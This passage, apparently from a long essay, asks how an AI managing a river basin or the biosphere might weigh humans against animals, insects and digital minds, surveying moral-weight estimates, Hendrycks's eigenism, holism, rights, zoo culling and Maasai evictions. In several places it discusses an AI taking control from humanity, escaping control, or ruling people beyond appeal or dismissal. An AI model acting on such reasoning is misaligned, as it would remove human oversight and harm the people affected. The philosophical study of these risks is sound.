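The same calculation can be done roughly for the whole planet. About 8.3 billion people are alive, and about 24 billion chickens are on farms at any one time. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* reports the philosopher William MacAskill's figure of 100 billion farmed fish. For insects, the calculation can use Pearce's figure of 10 quintillion, although the true number could easily be several times smaller. The human share of the total weight is the number of humans, who each have a weight of 1, divided by the sum of headcount times weight for all four groups.

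Utilitarians count equal amounts of welfare equally, and a fly may be capable of much less welfare than a person, so few of them would have the AI give every animal equal weight.

Another way is to count neurons, on the theory that a bigger brain can feel more. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's has about 200 million. Researchers have counted 8 to 13 million cells in zebrafish brains, so 10 million is a low estimate for a farmed fish. A small insect has about 100,000 neurons.

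*Welfare Range Estimates*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, offers a third set of weights. It compares the gap between the best and worst experiences an animal can have with the same gap in humans. Its median estimates are 0.332 for chickens, 0.089 for carp and 0.013 for black soldier flies. The calculation below uses the carp figure for all fish and the fly figure for all insects.

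| Weights | Chicken | Fish | Insect | Human share, leaving out insects | Human share, with insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per head | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6% | 0.00000008% |
| Neuron counts | 0.0023 | 0.00012 | 0.0000012 | 99% | 0.07% |
| Rethink Priorities' medians | 0.332 | 0.089 | 0.013 | 33% | 0.000006% |

Humans therefore have nearly all the weight or almost none, depending on choices that no experiment has settled. The most important choice is whether to include insects. Humanity would outweigh them only if an insect counted for less than about a billionth of a person. Weighting by neuron count would give humans only 0.7% of the total even if there were a tenth as many insects.

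The human share also depends on which other animals are counted. The table leaves out cattle, pigs, shrimp and all wild animals except insects. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) puts the world's chickens and fish at 3.9 trillion, most of which must be wild fish. Including that many fish, while still excluding insects, lowers the human share on Rethink Priorities' medians from 33% to about 2%.

No instrument measures how intensely a hen suffers, so Rethink Priorities looked for indirect evidence. Its researchers searched the scientific literature for more than 90 traits that might go with stronger feelings, such as the ability to drop a habit that has stopped bringing rewards. They fed the results into several models, then adjusted for the chance that a species feels nothing at all and the possibility that some animals experience time faster than people do. They assumed that welfare consists only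 of good and bad experiences, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally no matter who has them. They estimate that dropping the first assumption might cut the animals' figures by about two-thirds. If insects are excluded, that would raise the human share from 33% to 60%.

Rethink Priorities calls its figures placeholders, and its ranges are very wide. For chickens, the middle 90% of the estimates runs from 0.002 to 0.869. If every animal is at the bottom of its range, people have more than 99% of the weight even with insects included, because the fly's figure rounds to zero. If every animal is at the top, people have about 10% of the weight with insects excluded. The researchers find it implausible that bees scored higher than salmon, but they left the result unchanged because they had no principled way to correct it.

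The project continued in *Weighing Animal Welfare*, a book edited by the philosopher Bob Fischer, which describes its results as tentative. Its average estimates are 0.24 for carp and 0.40 for chickens. Averages and medians are not strictly comparable, but with the book's figures the human share without insects would be 20% rather than 33%. An AI that updated its weights as the research came in could greatly change how it treated people solely because the estimates had changed.

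Neuron counts are more precise, but it is far from clear that they measure the right thing. In a separate report, Rethink Priorities concludes that they should not be the only stand-in for moral weight but cannot be dismissed entirely. Neuron counts match many people's intuitions better, though a defender of animals will suspect that this is why people like them.

A welfare range describes how strong an experience can be at one moment, but the value of a whole life also depends on its length. These figures therefore don't mean that a person's life is worth three chickens' lives. In Rethink Priorities' example, an animal with half a human's welfare range and a ten-year lifespan has one-sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a human who lives to eighty.

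### From weights to decisions

A species with 99% of the weight would not necessarily get 99% of the AI's resources. An AI that maximised V would put each extra unit of water, money or land where it added most, which depends on how much it takes to help each species. Suppose a sum of money could either move 100 hens out of cages for a year or pay for a treatment that raises one person's welfare by 0.3 for a year. On Rethink Priorities' weights, moving the hens adds 8.3, so the AI would spend the money on them. Once no hens were left in cages, the next best use of the money might well be a hospital.

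Insects have almost all the weight in all three sets, yet an AI might spend little on them because nobody knows how to improve a beetle's life. People may also be cheap to help, since an inexpensive vaccine can save a child from decades of disability.

The larger danger to people comes from side effects. By Rethink Priorities' median estimates, improving the average insect's welfare by one sixteen-millionth of the distance from neutral to best would add as much value as moving every human from neutral to best. Almost everything people do to land changes how many insects live there. If the average insect's life is slightly bad, the AI has a reason to pave a meadow. If it is slightly good, the AI has a reason to replace a town with a meadow. What people are allowed to build would then depend on whether w is slightly above or below zero for an ant, which nobody can currently determine.

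An AI without enough robots would also have a practical reason to keep people healthy and cooperative, whatever their moral weight, because it would need them to repair turbines and count fish in rivers that have no sensors. This would protect only people with useful skills, and only until machines could do their work more cheaply. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from roughly 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960 as farmers bought tractors, even though farmers thought no less of horses than before.

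### Digital minds

Adding a trillion digital minds (AI systems that can feel), each with the weight of one person, would reduce the human share on Rethink Priorities' medians from 33% to 0.8% before counting any insects. Unlike the number of existing ants, the number of digital minds is something an AI could choose. If they produce more happiness per unit of electricity than people do, the way to raise V is to build data centres until the resources run out.

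In *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay published in AI Frontiers in September 2026, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks criticizes total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest sum of welfare. He argues that if AIs can be happier and more numerous than humans, the theory implies that people should give them everything, even if humanity dies out. Hendrycks thinks AI could produce a real "utility monster", a being that gets more pleasure from any resource than anyone else could. Philosophers have long used this imaginary being as an objection to utilitarianism.

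Hendrycks discusses a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that considers giving such beings 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. He thinks this shows which side utilitarians would take if they had to choose, but Shulman and Bostrom offered the split as a way to avoid the choice. A utilitarian would get 99.99% of what they wanted, and humans might get most of what they wanted too, because an economy run by digital minds could be so large that even 0.01% of it would make everybody rich.

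Hendrycks worries partly about the people who build AI. He imagines voters deciding to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge. Engineers who thought this would deprive the universe of an enormous amount of happiness might then release an AI able to take control, accepting some risk of human extinction. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior.

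*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a forum post that recommends the essay, drew several objections. One commenter replied that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, since AIs may feel nothing or may suffer. The same commenter complained that Hendrycks treats impartiality as refuted because he dislikes its conclusions, and pointed out that slave owners disliked its conclusions too. Another commenter warned that an AI that escaped control would probably pursue some arbitrary goal and make nobody happy.

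Hendrycks is right that a sum of welfare gives humans no special protection. Doubt about AI sentience also protects humans less than it seems to. If there is a 1% chance that a trillion digital minds can feel as much as people, their expected weight equals that of 10 billion people, which is more than humanity's. Doubt does give a utilitarian a good reason to wait, because extinction is permanent and data centres can be built later. The comparison with slavery is a fair warning against trusting one's dislikes, but slave owners could free their slaves and survive, whereas the outcome at issue here is human extinction.

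Hendrycks's evidence about the builders is weaker. It consists largely of Critch's estimate and the builders' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction.

### Weighting by connection

Hendrycks's alternative, eigenism, keeps the sum but replaces moral weight with "connectedness". Each agent multiplies everyone's welfare by the degree to which they carry the agent's own pattern of memories, values and relationships:

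S = Σ (c × w)

He compares this pattern to a mosaic. If only a woman and her sister remember their grandmother's kitchen, each gets half the credit for that tile. If 400 million people share a language, each gets a 400-millionth of the credit for it. A being's connectedness, c, is its total credit divided by all the information in the pattern, so the values of c for everyone alive add up to 1.

Dividing the credit for a pattern among everyone who shares it blocks replacement. Suppose the pattern belongs to a community of 1,000 people with a welfare of 0.8, and a fifth of it is generic, such as a common language. Then 9,000 strangers arrive who share only the generic part and have a welfare of 0.1. The utilitarian total rises from 800 to 1,700, but the community's eigenist score falls from 0.8 to about 0.67, because nine-tenths of the credit for the generic fifth has moved from happy people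 to barely happy ones. The score never falls below 0.66 however many more such strangers arrive, so their numbers alone can't justify replacing the community or lower its score very much.

*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a blog post written before the September essay, criticizes almost every part of this. It argues that under eigenism, if a man is being tortured, a million exact copies of him, also tortured, would add almost nothing, because they would only divide his share of the concern. If everyone on Earth were miserable, adding a crowd of slightly less miserable people would count as an improvement. The post also objects that eigenism gives people the wrong reason to help their children, who matter for their own sake and not because they are partly their parents.

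In Hendrycks's estimates of connectedness for a typical person, the person's own share is 0.577, a spouse's is 0.093, and the world's 7.8 billion foreign strangers have 0.0049 in total. The person therefore counts more than a hundred times as much as all those strangers combined. A family dog, at 0.0038, counts about three-quarters as much as all the strangers, which a commenter on the forum post called "actually repugnant". The dog counts about ten times as much as all the chickens and fish in the world.

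Hendrycks describes these numbers as illustrative. He adds that people have further reasons not to harm strangers, because everyone gains from living in a society that condemns cruelty. But those reasons depend on what strangers and their allies can do in return, and chickens can do nothing. The objection about copies is harder to answer with better numbers, because dividing the concern is what stops trillions of contented AIs from outweighing humanity.

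How much a managing AI weighed human interests would depend largely on whose pattern it used. If it used its own, it would protect the people it shared a history with. Hendrycks therefore favours "identity engineering", in which AIs form long, private relationships with particular people and come to regard those people's welfare as part of their own. A single system managing the biosphere for billions of people could hardly form such relationships. Hendrycks warns that a central model that serves everyone in the same generic way has almost no connection to any of them and would lose nothing of itself by destroying them.

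However, he also argues that a public official should act for the existing community's pattern, so a mayor of Chicago may not sell the parks to power a utility monster. An AI could hold office on those terms. But the people who appointed it would set the terms, and the interests of a fish species or a foreign city outside the community's pattern would count for very little.

### Plain members of the land community

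Holists reject any sum over individuals as the right objective. The American forester and ecologist Aldo Leopold gave the best-known statement of their view in "The Land Ethic", an essay in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949). He wanted people to see themselves as belonging to a community with soils, waters, plants and animals, each person a "plain member and citizen" of it rather than its conqueror. He wrote that an action is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the community of life, and wrong when it tends otherwise.

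An AI that followed this rule would judge a carp by its effect on the river, without needing to know what the carp feels. It would judge a farmer the same way, and unfavorably, since farms take most of the basin's water.

In 1980 the philosopher J. Baird Callicott argued that an individual's value depends on its contribution to the whole community of life, so one deer is less precious when there are many deer. By that reasoning, one human among 8.3 billion would be worth very little. Tom Regan, who believed that individual animals have rights, called such views "environmental fascism" in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He asked what would be wrong with killing one of the community's many humans to save a rare wildflower if the flower contributed more to it.

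Callicott later replied that the land ethic adds to older duties without cancelling them. He compared a person's communities to the rings of a tree, with the family at the centre, then neighbours, nation and humanity, and the community of life outermost. Duties to the older and closer communities generally come first, so a person may not kill a neighbour to save a wildflower. He added a second principle, that stronger interests come before weaker ones, which overrides the first. He thought the survival of ancient forest and its spotted owls in the Pacific Northwest had a stronger claim than loggers' jobs, because the loggers could find other work.

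This answer to Regan is reasonable as long as a human is applying it, because the inner rings protect people and humans are born into those rings. Callicott followed Hume and Darwin in tracing duties to feelings that evolved because human ancestors lived in groups. An AI has no family or ancestors of that kind. If it shares only the outermost community with the farmer, nothing comes before its duty to the land, and Regan's objection applies in full. If it also belongs to a community of AIs, then under Callicott's first principle it should put AIs ahead of both the farmer and the fish.

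Living and working with people might give an AI some claim to belong to their community, but probably a weaker one than a human outsider would have. A foreign doctor who has treated a valley's children for thirty years belongs there more than a native who left at eighteen. She needs her neighbours' goodwill, can lose her practice and will grow old among them. An AI that ran the valley's sluice gates for thirty years, and whose decisions no one could appeal, would share almost none of this. It would also have spent the same thirty years in every other valley.

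People could instead appoint the AI to represent their communities, as an ambassador represents a country that may not be her own. Its priorities would then depend on which communities those people belong to. That would restore the protection for human interests, provided that somebody could dismiss the AI if it began to act for the forest instead.

### Limits on what the totals can justify

People who distrust all these objectives could restrict what the AI may do in pursuit of its objective instead of changing the objective. Rights are the oldest such restriction. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as limits on action rather than goals to promote. An AI bound by a right to life could not kill one person to prevent five murders or to please a trillion machines.

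Such a right forbids killing but doesn't require rescue. An AI could obey it while sending vaccines and water elsewhere, so people would also need a claim to some share of what they live on. The right is also hard to apply to risk, because every dam, medicine and change in river flow might kill somebody. If the AI may never risk a life, it can do nothing. But if it may expose each person to a one-in-a-million risk of death, a policy that affects all 8.3 billion people could still be expected to kill about 8,300 of them.

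Most defenders of rights allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe. If losses in insect welfare can add up to a catastrophe, there will always be a large enough total to justify an exception, and the right will protect no one. The right limits decisions only if some totals can never justify an exception. Anyone who grants the right only to humans must also explain why Regan was wrong to grant one to pigs.

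A priority rule puts one kind of claim ahead of another. For example, it might require an AI to secure everybody's food, water and shelter before it does anything for other animals. If the ranking is strict, no amount of animal agony can outweigh the smallest improvement in human safety. There are always more improvements to make, such as installing another railing or studying another rare disease, so the AI might never help other animals. A looser ranking avoids this, but it again lets large enough animal interests outweigh human ones.

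Other priority rules favour whoever is worst off, an approach philosophers call prioritarianism. Hendrycks shows how to build one into his sum by replacing welfare with a curve that flattens as welfare rises, so that a benefit to a starving person counts for more than the same benefit to a rich one. A setting called p controls how sharply the curve bends. At p = 0 it is a straight line, so every unit of welfare counts equally, and as p grows without limit, only the worst-off matter. At p = 1 it is the natural logarithm of welfare, which falls towards minus infinity as welfare approaches zero. If zero stands for death, no finite gain to others can make up for killing someone, which Hendrycks calls the "mathematical shadow of an absolute right".

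His next step removes the shadow. To cover lives worse than death, he changes the curve at p = 1 from ln(w) to ln(w + 1). At w = 0 this equals zero instead of minus infinity, so a death is again a finite loss that enough small gains can outweigh. He also lets p vary with how irreplaceable someone is. The only doctor in a rural town might get strong protection, but a newcomer whom nobody would miss could get much less.

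Even a flawless rule of giving priority to the worst-off would not favour humans as such. In the village, the hens are the worst-off, so the rule would strengthen the case for spending on cages. In the wild, it would lead the AI to help starving fawns before comfortable farmers. The rule protects people and hens alike from being made miserable for the sake of others who are already well off.

Another approach is to limit what the AI may add together. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician receiving painful electric shocks in a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for millions of viewers. Scanlon thought their enjoyment should not outweigh his pain, however many were watching, because no single viewer had a complaint as serious as his. Under a rule like this, trillions of mild pleasures could never justify letting one person die.

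But somebody has to decide which complaints are serious enough to count. Many people think that preventing enough broken legs could outweigh preventing one death, and that preventing enough sprained ankles could outweigh preventing one broken leg. Repeating such steps eventually implies that preventing enough trivial harms could outweigh preventing a death, and a rule that blocks this conclusion has to draw a line between two harms that are almost equally bad. The rule also wouldn't protect humans from a digital mind capable of a trillion times a human's pleasure, because that mind's single complaint would be bigger than anyone else's.

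Capping the total weight of nonhuman beings would prevent insects from dominating the AI's decisions. The AI could, for example, reserve at least half the weight in any decision for humans, however many other beings there were and however much they could feel. But once the cap applied, the animals' combined weight would stay the same even if a billion more hens were put in cages. The AI could avoid this by capping only happiness and counting all suffering in full, but then insects would dominate its decisions again if their lives are bad.

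Finally, the AI could reserve a fixed percentage for people, as in Shulman and Bostrom's split. The value of that share depends on what it is a percentage of. They had in mind an economy vastly larger than today's, in which 0.01% would make people rich. Applied to the Earth's habitable land, 0.01% is about 11,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Jamaica, for 8.3 billion people. The basin council's mandate is safer because it guarantees the town at least 12 units of water a day rather than a percentage of the river. That minimum would still need revising if the town doubled in size, and it could not be met in a drought that left the river with 10 units a day.

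## What would management ask of people?

A guarantee of 12 units of water protects the town from getting too little. An AI in charge of the basin would also have to stop people from taking too much. Managers of zoos and reserves have long done this with animals. They control how many animals there are, which ones breed, where they live, what they eat, where they can go and which other species they meet. An AI could apply all these controls to humans, gently or by force.

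| What the manager controls | With animals | Mild form for people | Coercive form for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Set a target, then move or kill the surplus | Child benefits, immigration quotas | Expulsion or killing |
| Breeding | Choose the pairs, give contraceptives | Free contraception, tax breaks for small families | Birth limits, forced sterilisation |
| Range | Fences and enclosures | Zoning, buying land from willing sellers | Eviction |
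| Food | Fixed diets, winter feeding | Taxes on beef, subsidies for beans | Rationing, bans |
| Movement | Transfers between sites, tracking collars | Road tolls, visitor permits | Internal passports, confinement |
| Contact with other species | Separate predators from prey, vaccinate | Fishing seasons, dog licences | Bans on livestock, compulsory slaughter of herds |

Governments already use all the mild forms, such as fishing seasons, which few people would call population management. They have also used most of the coercive forms. Britain rationed food from 1940 to 1954, and in 2001 it slaughtered more than six million farm animals, many of them healthy, to stop foot-and-mouth disease. China limited many couples to one child from about 1980 to 2015. India sterilised about eight million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under threat of losing wages or housing.

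These governments relied on laws, emergency powers or the authority of a ruling party, which affected how well people could resist. Indians voted out their government in March 1977, partly because of the sterilisations. Chinese couples could not do this, and their limit ended only when the leadership began to worry about an ageing population. No government today openly claims the right to kill healthy residents because there are too many of them.

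Unlike most governments, a zoo holds all the controls at once. Someone who dislikes the food taxes in one basin can move to the next valley, unless the same manager also controls movement and runs that valley.

### Do managed animals live longer?

Most mammals live longer in zoos than in the wild. Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, compared zoo records for 59 species with published data on wild populations. They defined longevity as the age by which 90% of the animals that reached their first birthday had died. By this measure, 84% of the species lived longer in zoos, including all the carnivores.

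The gains were largest for animals that breed early and often and die young in the wild. Zoos protect them from predators, hunger and disease. Animals that mature late, have few young and already live long in the wild gained less, and some lost a little. Part of this difference may be out of date. To avoid bias, the researchers used only generations that had almost entirely died out, so their figures for long-lived species reflect how zoos kept animals decades ago.

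Elephants do much worse. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) covers 786 females in European zoos. African females born in zoos had a median lifespan of 16.9 years, compared with 56 years for those in Kenya's Amboseli National Park that died naturally. With elephants killed by people, deliberately or by accident, included, the Amboseli median was still 35.9 years. The zoo figure comes from a small number of births, so its upper limit is unknown, but adults also died at a higher rate in zoos. In 2005, after some improvement, an adult African female in a zoo was still 2.8 times as likely to die in a given year as one in Amboseli facing only natural causes.

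Clubb and colleagues compared Asian elephants in zoos with those working in Burma's state timber industry, which were also under human management. Females born in captivity had a median lifespan of 18.9 years in zoos and 41.7 in the timber camps. Moving an Asian elephant between zoos raised her risk of death by half for four years. The researchers suspect that stress, obesity or both shorten zoo elephants' lives. Whatever the cause, the kind of management seems to matter a great deal, since the timber elephants hauled logs and still lived twice as long.

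Zoo keepers have learned to keep some animals alive longer. According to *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances*, females of the four species studied now have a life expectancy in zoos 1.65 to 3.55 times that in the wild, whereas before 1990 most lived about as long in either place. But animals that live longer aren't necessarily healthier. *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* reports a median survival age of about 21 years in zoos and 13.5 in the wild, yet chemical marks on the zoo birds' DNA suggested that they were ageing faster. Tidière and colleagues note that zoo carnivores are especially prone to abnormal behaviour despite their longer lives, and warn against using survival figures to judge whether zoos are ethical.

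Humans, like elephants, mature late and have few young, and most people are already protected from predators, so the largest gains that zoos offer would not apply to them. Many could still gain a lot from better food and medicine, since people in Japan live about 30 years longer than people in the poorest countries. Zoos combine medical care with confinement, but AI management of humans need not. An AI could bring a vaccine to a village without deciding where the villagers may live.

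### Surplus animals

Animals that live long and breed steadily eventually fill their enclosure. Nuremberg Zoo reports in *Baboon Population Management* (2025) that it had 43 Guinea baboons in a space designed for 25, and that crowding led to more fights and bite wounds. The zoo had tried contraception but stopped in 2018 because the treated females became permanently infertile. Since 2011, only two zoos had taken any of the baboons, 16 in all. The zoo found no safe place to release them, and it says a Welsh sanctuary named by campaigners never answered its questions about space and housing.

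On 29 July 2025 the zoo killed 12 healthy adult baboons despite protests (Associated Press, *German zoo faces protests after killing 12 healthy baboons*, 2025). Staff and outside scientists had drawn up a decision tree for each animal, covering its fitness and age, the balance of the sexes, and whether it was pregnant or nursing. The zoo fed the meat to its lions and tigers.

The zoo could have avoided this by sterilising the whole group years earlier. It refused because wild Guinea baboons are declining, European zoos want a reserve population, and it regards mating and raising young as basic needs. Some researchers want more zoos to follow this policy. The University of Zurich's *Rethinking Population Management in Zoos* summarises their argument that contraception leaves zoos with ageing animals that cannot fulfil a basic drive, and that zoos should let animals breed and cull the surplus.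 The German Animal Welfare Federation, in *German Animal Welfare Association calls for change of course*, replies that zoos should stop breeding animals they will have to kill. It says such killing has become common in several German zoos, which do not publish figures.

The zoo's reasoning depends on a fixed amount of space, a belief that breeding is part of a good life, and a greater concern for the group than for any one member. A manager that reasoned this way about humans could reach the same conclusion without cruel motives. A strict ban on killing would rule out that conclusion, but the manager would then have to limit births, find more land or accept more crowding.

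Leaving animal numbers alone doesn't avoid the problem either, as managers found at the Oostvaardersplassen, a Dutch reserve. They brought in cattle in 1983, horses in 1984 and red deer in 1992 to keep the grass short for geese, according to *Natural processes, animal welfare*, a report by the international committee ICMO2. They then intervened as little as possible. The herds multiplied, and more and more animals died in late winter. A fence kept them from looking for food elsewhere, and DutchNews (2018) reports that budget cuts had ended a plan to link the reserve to a larger natural area, the Veluwe.

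More than half of the 5,230 large grazing animals in the Dutch reserve Oostvaardersplassen died in the winter of 2017–18. Forestry staff shot most of them because they were starving, according to DutchNews' *Animal numbers in Oostvaardersplassen reserve must be further reduced* (2018). The large herds had also damaged some of the habitats the reserve was supposed to protect. An advisory committee recommended keeping fewer animals, but its chairman, Pieter van Geel, left the decision to the province. He wrote in the report of the Commissie Van Geel (2018) that comparing apples with pears is the job of a government and its elected representatives.

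The managers called their policy minimal intervention, although they had chosen the species and maintained the fence. An AI might similarly promise never to interfere with births or diets, while fixing the boundary of the land humans could use. If the population inside kept growing, starvation could limit it.

### People moved for conservation

Conservation has already forced many people from their homes, though nobody knows how many. In *Eviction for Conservation*, Brockington and Igoe (2006) gathered nearly 250 reports on 184 of the world's more than 100,000 protected areas. Nearly half of the studies of particular places recorded only that people had been moved, not what happened to them afterwards. Estimates of the number displaced in Africa alone range from 900,000 to 14.4 million.

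Conservation charities have helped to create some of the parks, but evictions depend on the state's power to take land for a public purpose. Brockington and Igoe call eviction the most violent thing a state can do to law-abiding citizens. They add that restrictions on using the land harm many more people, who keep their homes near a park but are no longer allowed to graze cattle, fish or gather firewood in it.

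The Ngorongoro Conservation Area in Tanzania is a well-documented current case. British officials moved Maasai herders there after making the Serengeti a national park in 1951, and in 1959 they set up the area as a permanent home that the herders would share with wildlife. The area's human population has since grown from 8,000 to more than 100,000, according to AFP's *Tanzania must stop forced evictions of Maasai* (2026), and the government says people are encroaching on wildlife habitat. By 2021 the government planned to move about 82,000 residents to Msomera, a village some 600 kilometres away, by 2027. Each family would get a house and two to five acres there.

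The government calls the move voluntary. Human Rights Watch's *It's Like Killing Culture*, based on interviews with nearly 100 people, describes how officials cut funding for clinics and schools, closed pastures and restricted movement through the gates, while rangers beat residents. Only the head of a household, usually a man, could register it to move, so wives had no say. The new houses stood on land other people were already using, and those people lost it.

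Several of these measures would look mild on their own, since governments everywhere close clinics and charge entry fees. Together, the measures left families with so little reason to stay that officials hardly needed to remove anyone physically. A rule forbidding a managing AI to evict people would therefore protect them very little if the AI also controlled their water, pasture and medical care.

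Two presidential commissions reported in March 2026. According to a critique from the Indigenous law programme at the University of Arizona (2026), one found that only 1,678 of about 23,000 households had moved, that residents had not taken part in the planning, and that the process relied on "inducement". That commission still recommended continuing the relocation. The critique also disputes the growth forecast behind the plan. At the official rate of 3.6% a year, the population would double in about 20 years, compared with about 44 years at an independent estimate of 1.6%. The commissions also treated tourism as harmless, although annual visitors had risen from about 592,000 to 884,000 in a decade. In August 2026 a United Nations committee on racial discrimination called for an end to forced evictions in a statement on the Maasai (summarised in UN Geneva, 2026), but it has no power to enforce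 this.

Evidence from tropical forests suggests that nature often doesn't do much better without people, which weakens the case for removing them. *Reduced deforestation and degradation in Indigenous Lands pan-tropically* (Sze, Carrasco and Childs, 2022) compared Indigenous lands with similar places that had no protection. Sze's thesis puts deforestation 17% to 26% lower on the Indigenous lands. These lands did about as well as official protected areas in Asia and better in Africa, according to the University of Sheffield's *Global study reveals that Indigenous lands protect tropical forests from deforestation*.

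Other results are more mixed. *Changing patterns in deforestation avoidance by different protection types* (Jusys, 2018) found that Indigenous lands in the Brazilian Amazon prevented the largest share of deforestation from 2001 to 2008, but that strictly protected areas prevented a larger share in the following years. Places that are both Indigenous and officially protected do best on a broader measure of how intact a forest is. Tree cover reveals little about hunting, so none of these results show that large animals are equally safe.

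Keeping the forest can also disadvantage people. *Socio-economic and environmental trade-offs in Amazonian protected areas and Indigenous territories* found that Indigenous territories cut deforestation by 48–83% compared with farming and mining, but their residents' benefits in income, sanitation and literacy were 18–36% smaller. The study covered 2000 to 2010, and the residents might have done better with more support.

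A wider review by Dawson (2024), *Is it just conservation?*, compared conservation projects by how much control local people had. Grist's *The key to better climate outcomes* reports that the review covered 648 studies, about half of which had data on results, and that projects worked better where communities had more autonomy. This may be partly because governments give autonomy to communities that already look after their land well. Even so, this evidence gives little support to a general policy of eviction. Practice has been slow to change, according to IIED's *Tackling barriers to social justice in conservation* (2026).

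### What humans can do that baboons cannot

Unlike the baboons at Nuremberg, who did not know about the decision trees, the Maasai knew about the relocation plan and fought it. Thousands of them protested in August 2024 (reddmonitor, *Tanzania must respect the rights of Maasai Indigenous People*), and after an international outcry the government set up the two commissions. Protest had slowed the plan but not defeated it, and when the commission counted, more than nine in ten households had not moved.

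People's ability to object also gives a manager better options. A farmer can name the price at which she would give up her water in August, and she may know that a cut in September would do less harm. A manager can't make such a deal with a deer to keep it out of a young forest, and a zoo has to guess what its elephants mind most. An AI could ask people what they mind, and would have good reason to if it wanted them to live well.

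But people can bargain only if they have something the other side wants. Tanzania wants foreign visitors and a good reputation, which gives outside critics some influence. An AI whose decisions couldn't be appealed, and which had machines to do its work, might need nothing from the farmer. It could still listen to her, but only because it chose to. Her understanding would also let it control her in ways that don't work on deer, such as with threats, rewards and clever arguments. Philosophers disagree on the separate question of whether people are free under such a ruler if nobody forces them to do anything.

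### Could technology remove the conflict?

A very capable AI might not need force, because it could reduce competition between people and other species. Suppose it designed an irrigation system that let the basin's farmers produce the same harvest with 45 units of water instead of 60. The town could keep its 15, and the river would have the 40 that the fish needs.

Changing what people eat offers the largest opportunity to return land to the wild, because farm animals take up so much land for the food they supply. Crops grown at the average yield of the world's other farmland could replace the calories from animal farming on about 2 million square kilometres and the protein on about 6 million. Animal farming now uses 38 million. If people switched because the new food was cheaper and tasted as good, more than 30 million square kilometres could return to the wild, over three times the area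 of the United States. The estimate is rough, but even half that area is more than any eviction programme could clear.

The switch would still hurt people. A rancher whose customers prefer a cheaper substitute loses his ranch even if nobody orders him off it. Politicians have already acted to protect such producers. Italy banned the sale of meat grown from animal cells in 2023, and Florida and Alabama did the same in 2024. An AI without power over legislatures would have to persuade them to allow the substitutes or compensate the people who lose out. For many Maasai, cattle are also the centre of a way of life, which a good imitation of beef would not replace.

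Spare land would not automatically go to wildlife either. Its owners might build houses or grow fuel on it, just as the basin's farmers might use the water they saved to plant another field. To keep the gains, the AI or a government would have to limit land and water use. Those limits would be much easier to accept than they would be today, because people would give up little to obey them, but somebody would still have to enforce them.

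How much enforcement was needed would depend on what the AI wanted. If a tenth of animal farming survived because some people refused the substitutes, a holist AI might tolerate it, since the remaining farming would take up only about 4 million square kilometres. But more than two billion chickens would still be on farms, and an AI devoted to sentient individuals would have to decide whether to override the people who wanted to eat them.

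Human numbers can also fall without coercion. Thai women had about six children each in the 1960s and about two by 1990, largely because a voluntary programme made contraception easy to get. But most people alive today will still be alive in thirty years, so an AI could not greatly reduce the population by then through contraception alone.

Some conflicts are over a particular place. Better fodder could reduce grazing around the Ngorongoro crater, and better alarms could keep lions away from the cattle. "We are used to living with wild animals," the herder Valerian Esuvat says in Down To Earth's *Maasai displacement fears grow as Tanzania moves to reshape Ngorongoro* (2026). Technology could make that easier if the manager were willing to share the land. But if the manager wanted people out of the crater, technology could not replace the land where Esuvat's ancestors lived.

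## Would people ruled by a benevolent AI be free?

Suppose the AI in charge of the river basin no longer needs to force anyone. The farms grow as much as before with less water, the fish spawn every year, and no farmer has found her gate shut in twenty years. Residents choose their own work, friends and religion. They cannot overrule or dismiss the AI, but it is kind to them and few would want to.

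In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined people surviving only as long as computers allowed it. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has welcomed the idea of becoming a pet. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that this would be a disaster even if the AI that owned us stayed kind forever.

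If Sparrow is right, people can decide against building such an AI without knowing how likely it is to go wrong. In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), the philosopher Morgan Luck, who disagrees with Sparrow, compares the choice to boarding a plane. People accept a small risk of a crash because the best case is a safe arrival. If the best case were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash.

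### Why kindness would not be enough

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, the leading modern philosopher of republicanism, an old tradition of thought about liberty unrelated to the American party. Pettit holds that people are free when nobody dominates them. One agent dominates another, in his definition, to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make.

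Power is arbitrary, in the sense used here, when its holder can use it at will and nothing forces the holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. It need not be random or foolish. A water court that shuts a farmer's gate under a law she can challenge and help to change interferes with her without dominating her, whereas a landlord who could cut off her water whenever he liked would dominate her even if he never did it. Luck's example is a rider who lets a horse wander where it pleases but still holds the reins.

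Sparrow's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
2. Power over people is arbitrary unless they can contest its use and, in the end, stop it.
3. People could not stop a superintelligence, because it could defeat any attempt to limit it.
4. Kindness makes the AI less likely to use its power against people, but it leaves the power in place.

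People living under a friendly superintelligence would therefore not be free. A dog with a kind owner is in the same position, because it can roam the house only as long as its owner allows. Dogs and cats also learn to please the people who feed them, and Sparrow expects that people would pander to an AI in the same way. They would then fail Pettit's "eyeball test", which holds that free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow adds that many women and employees already know what it is like to keep guessing the wishes of somebody who could make trouble for them on a whim.

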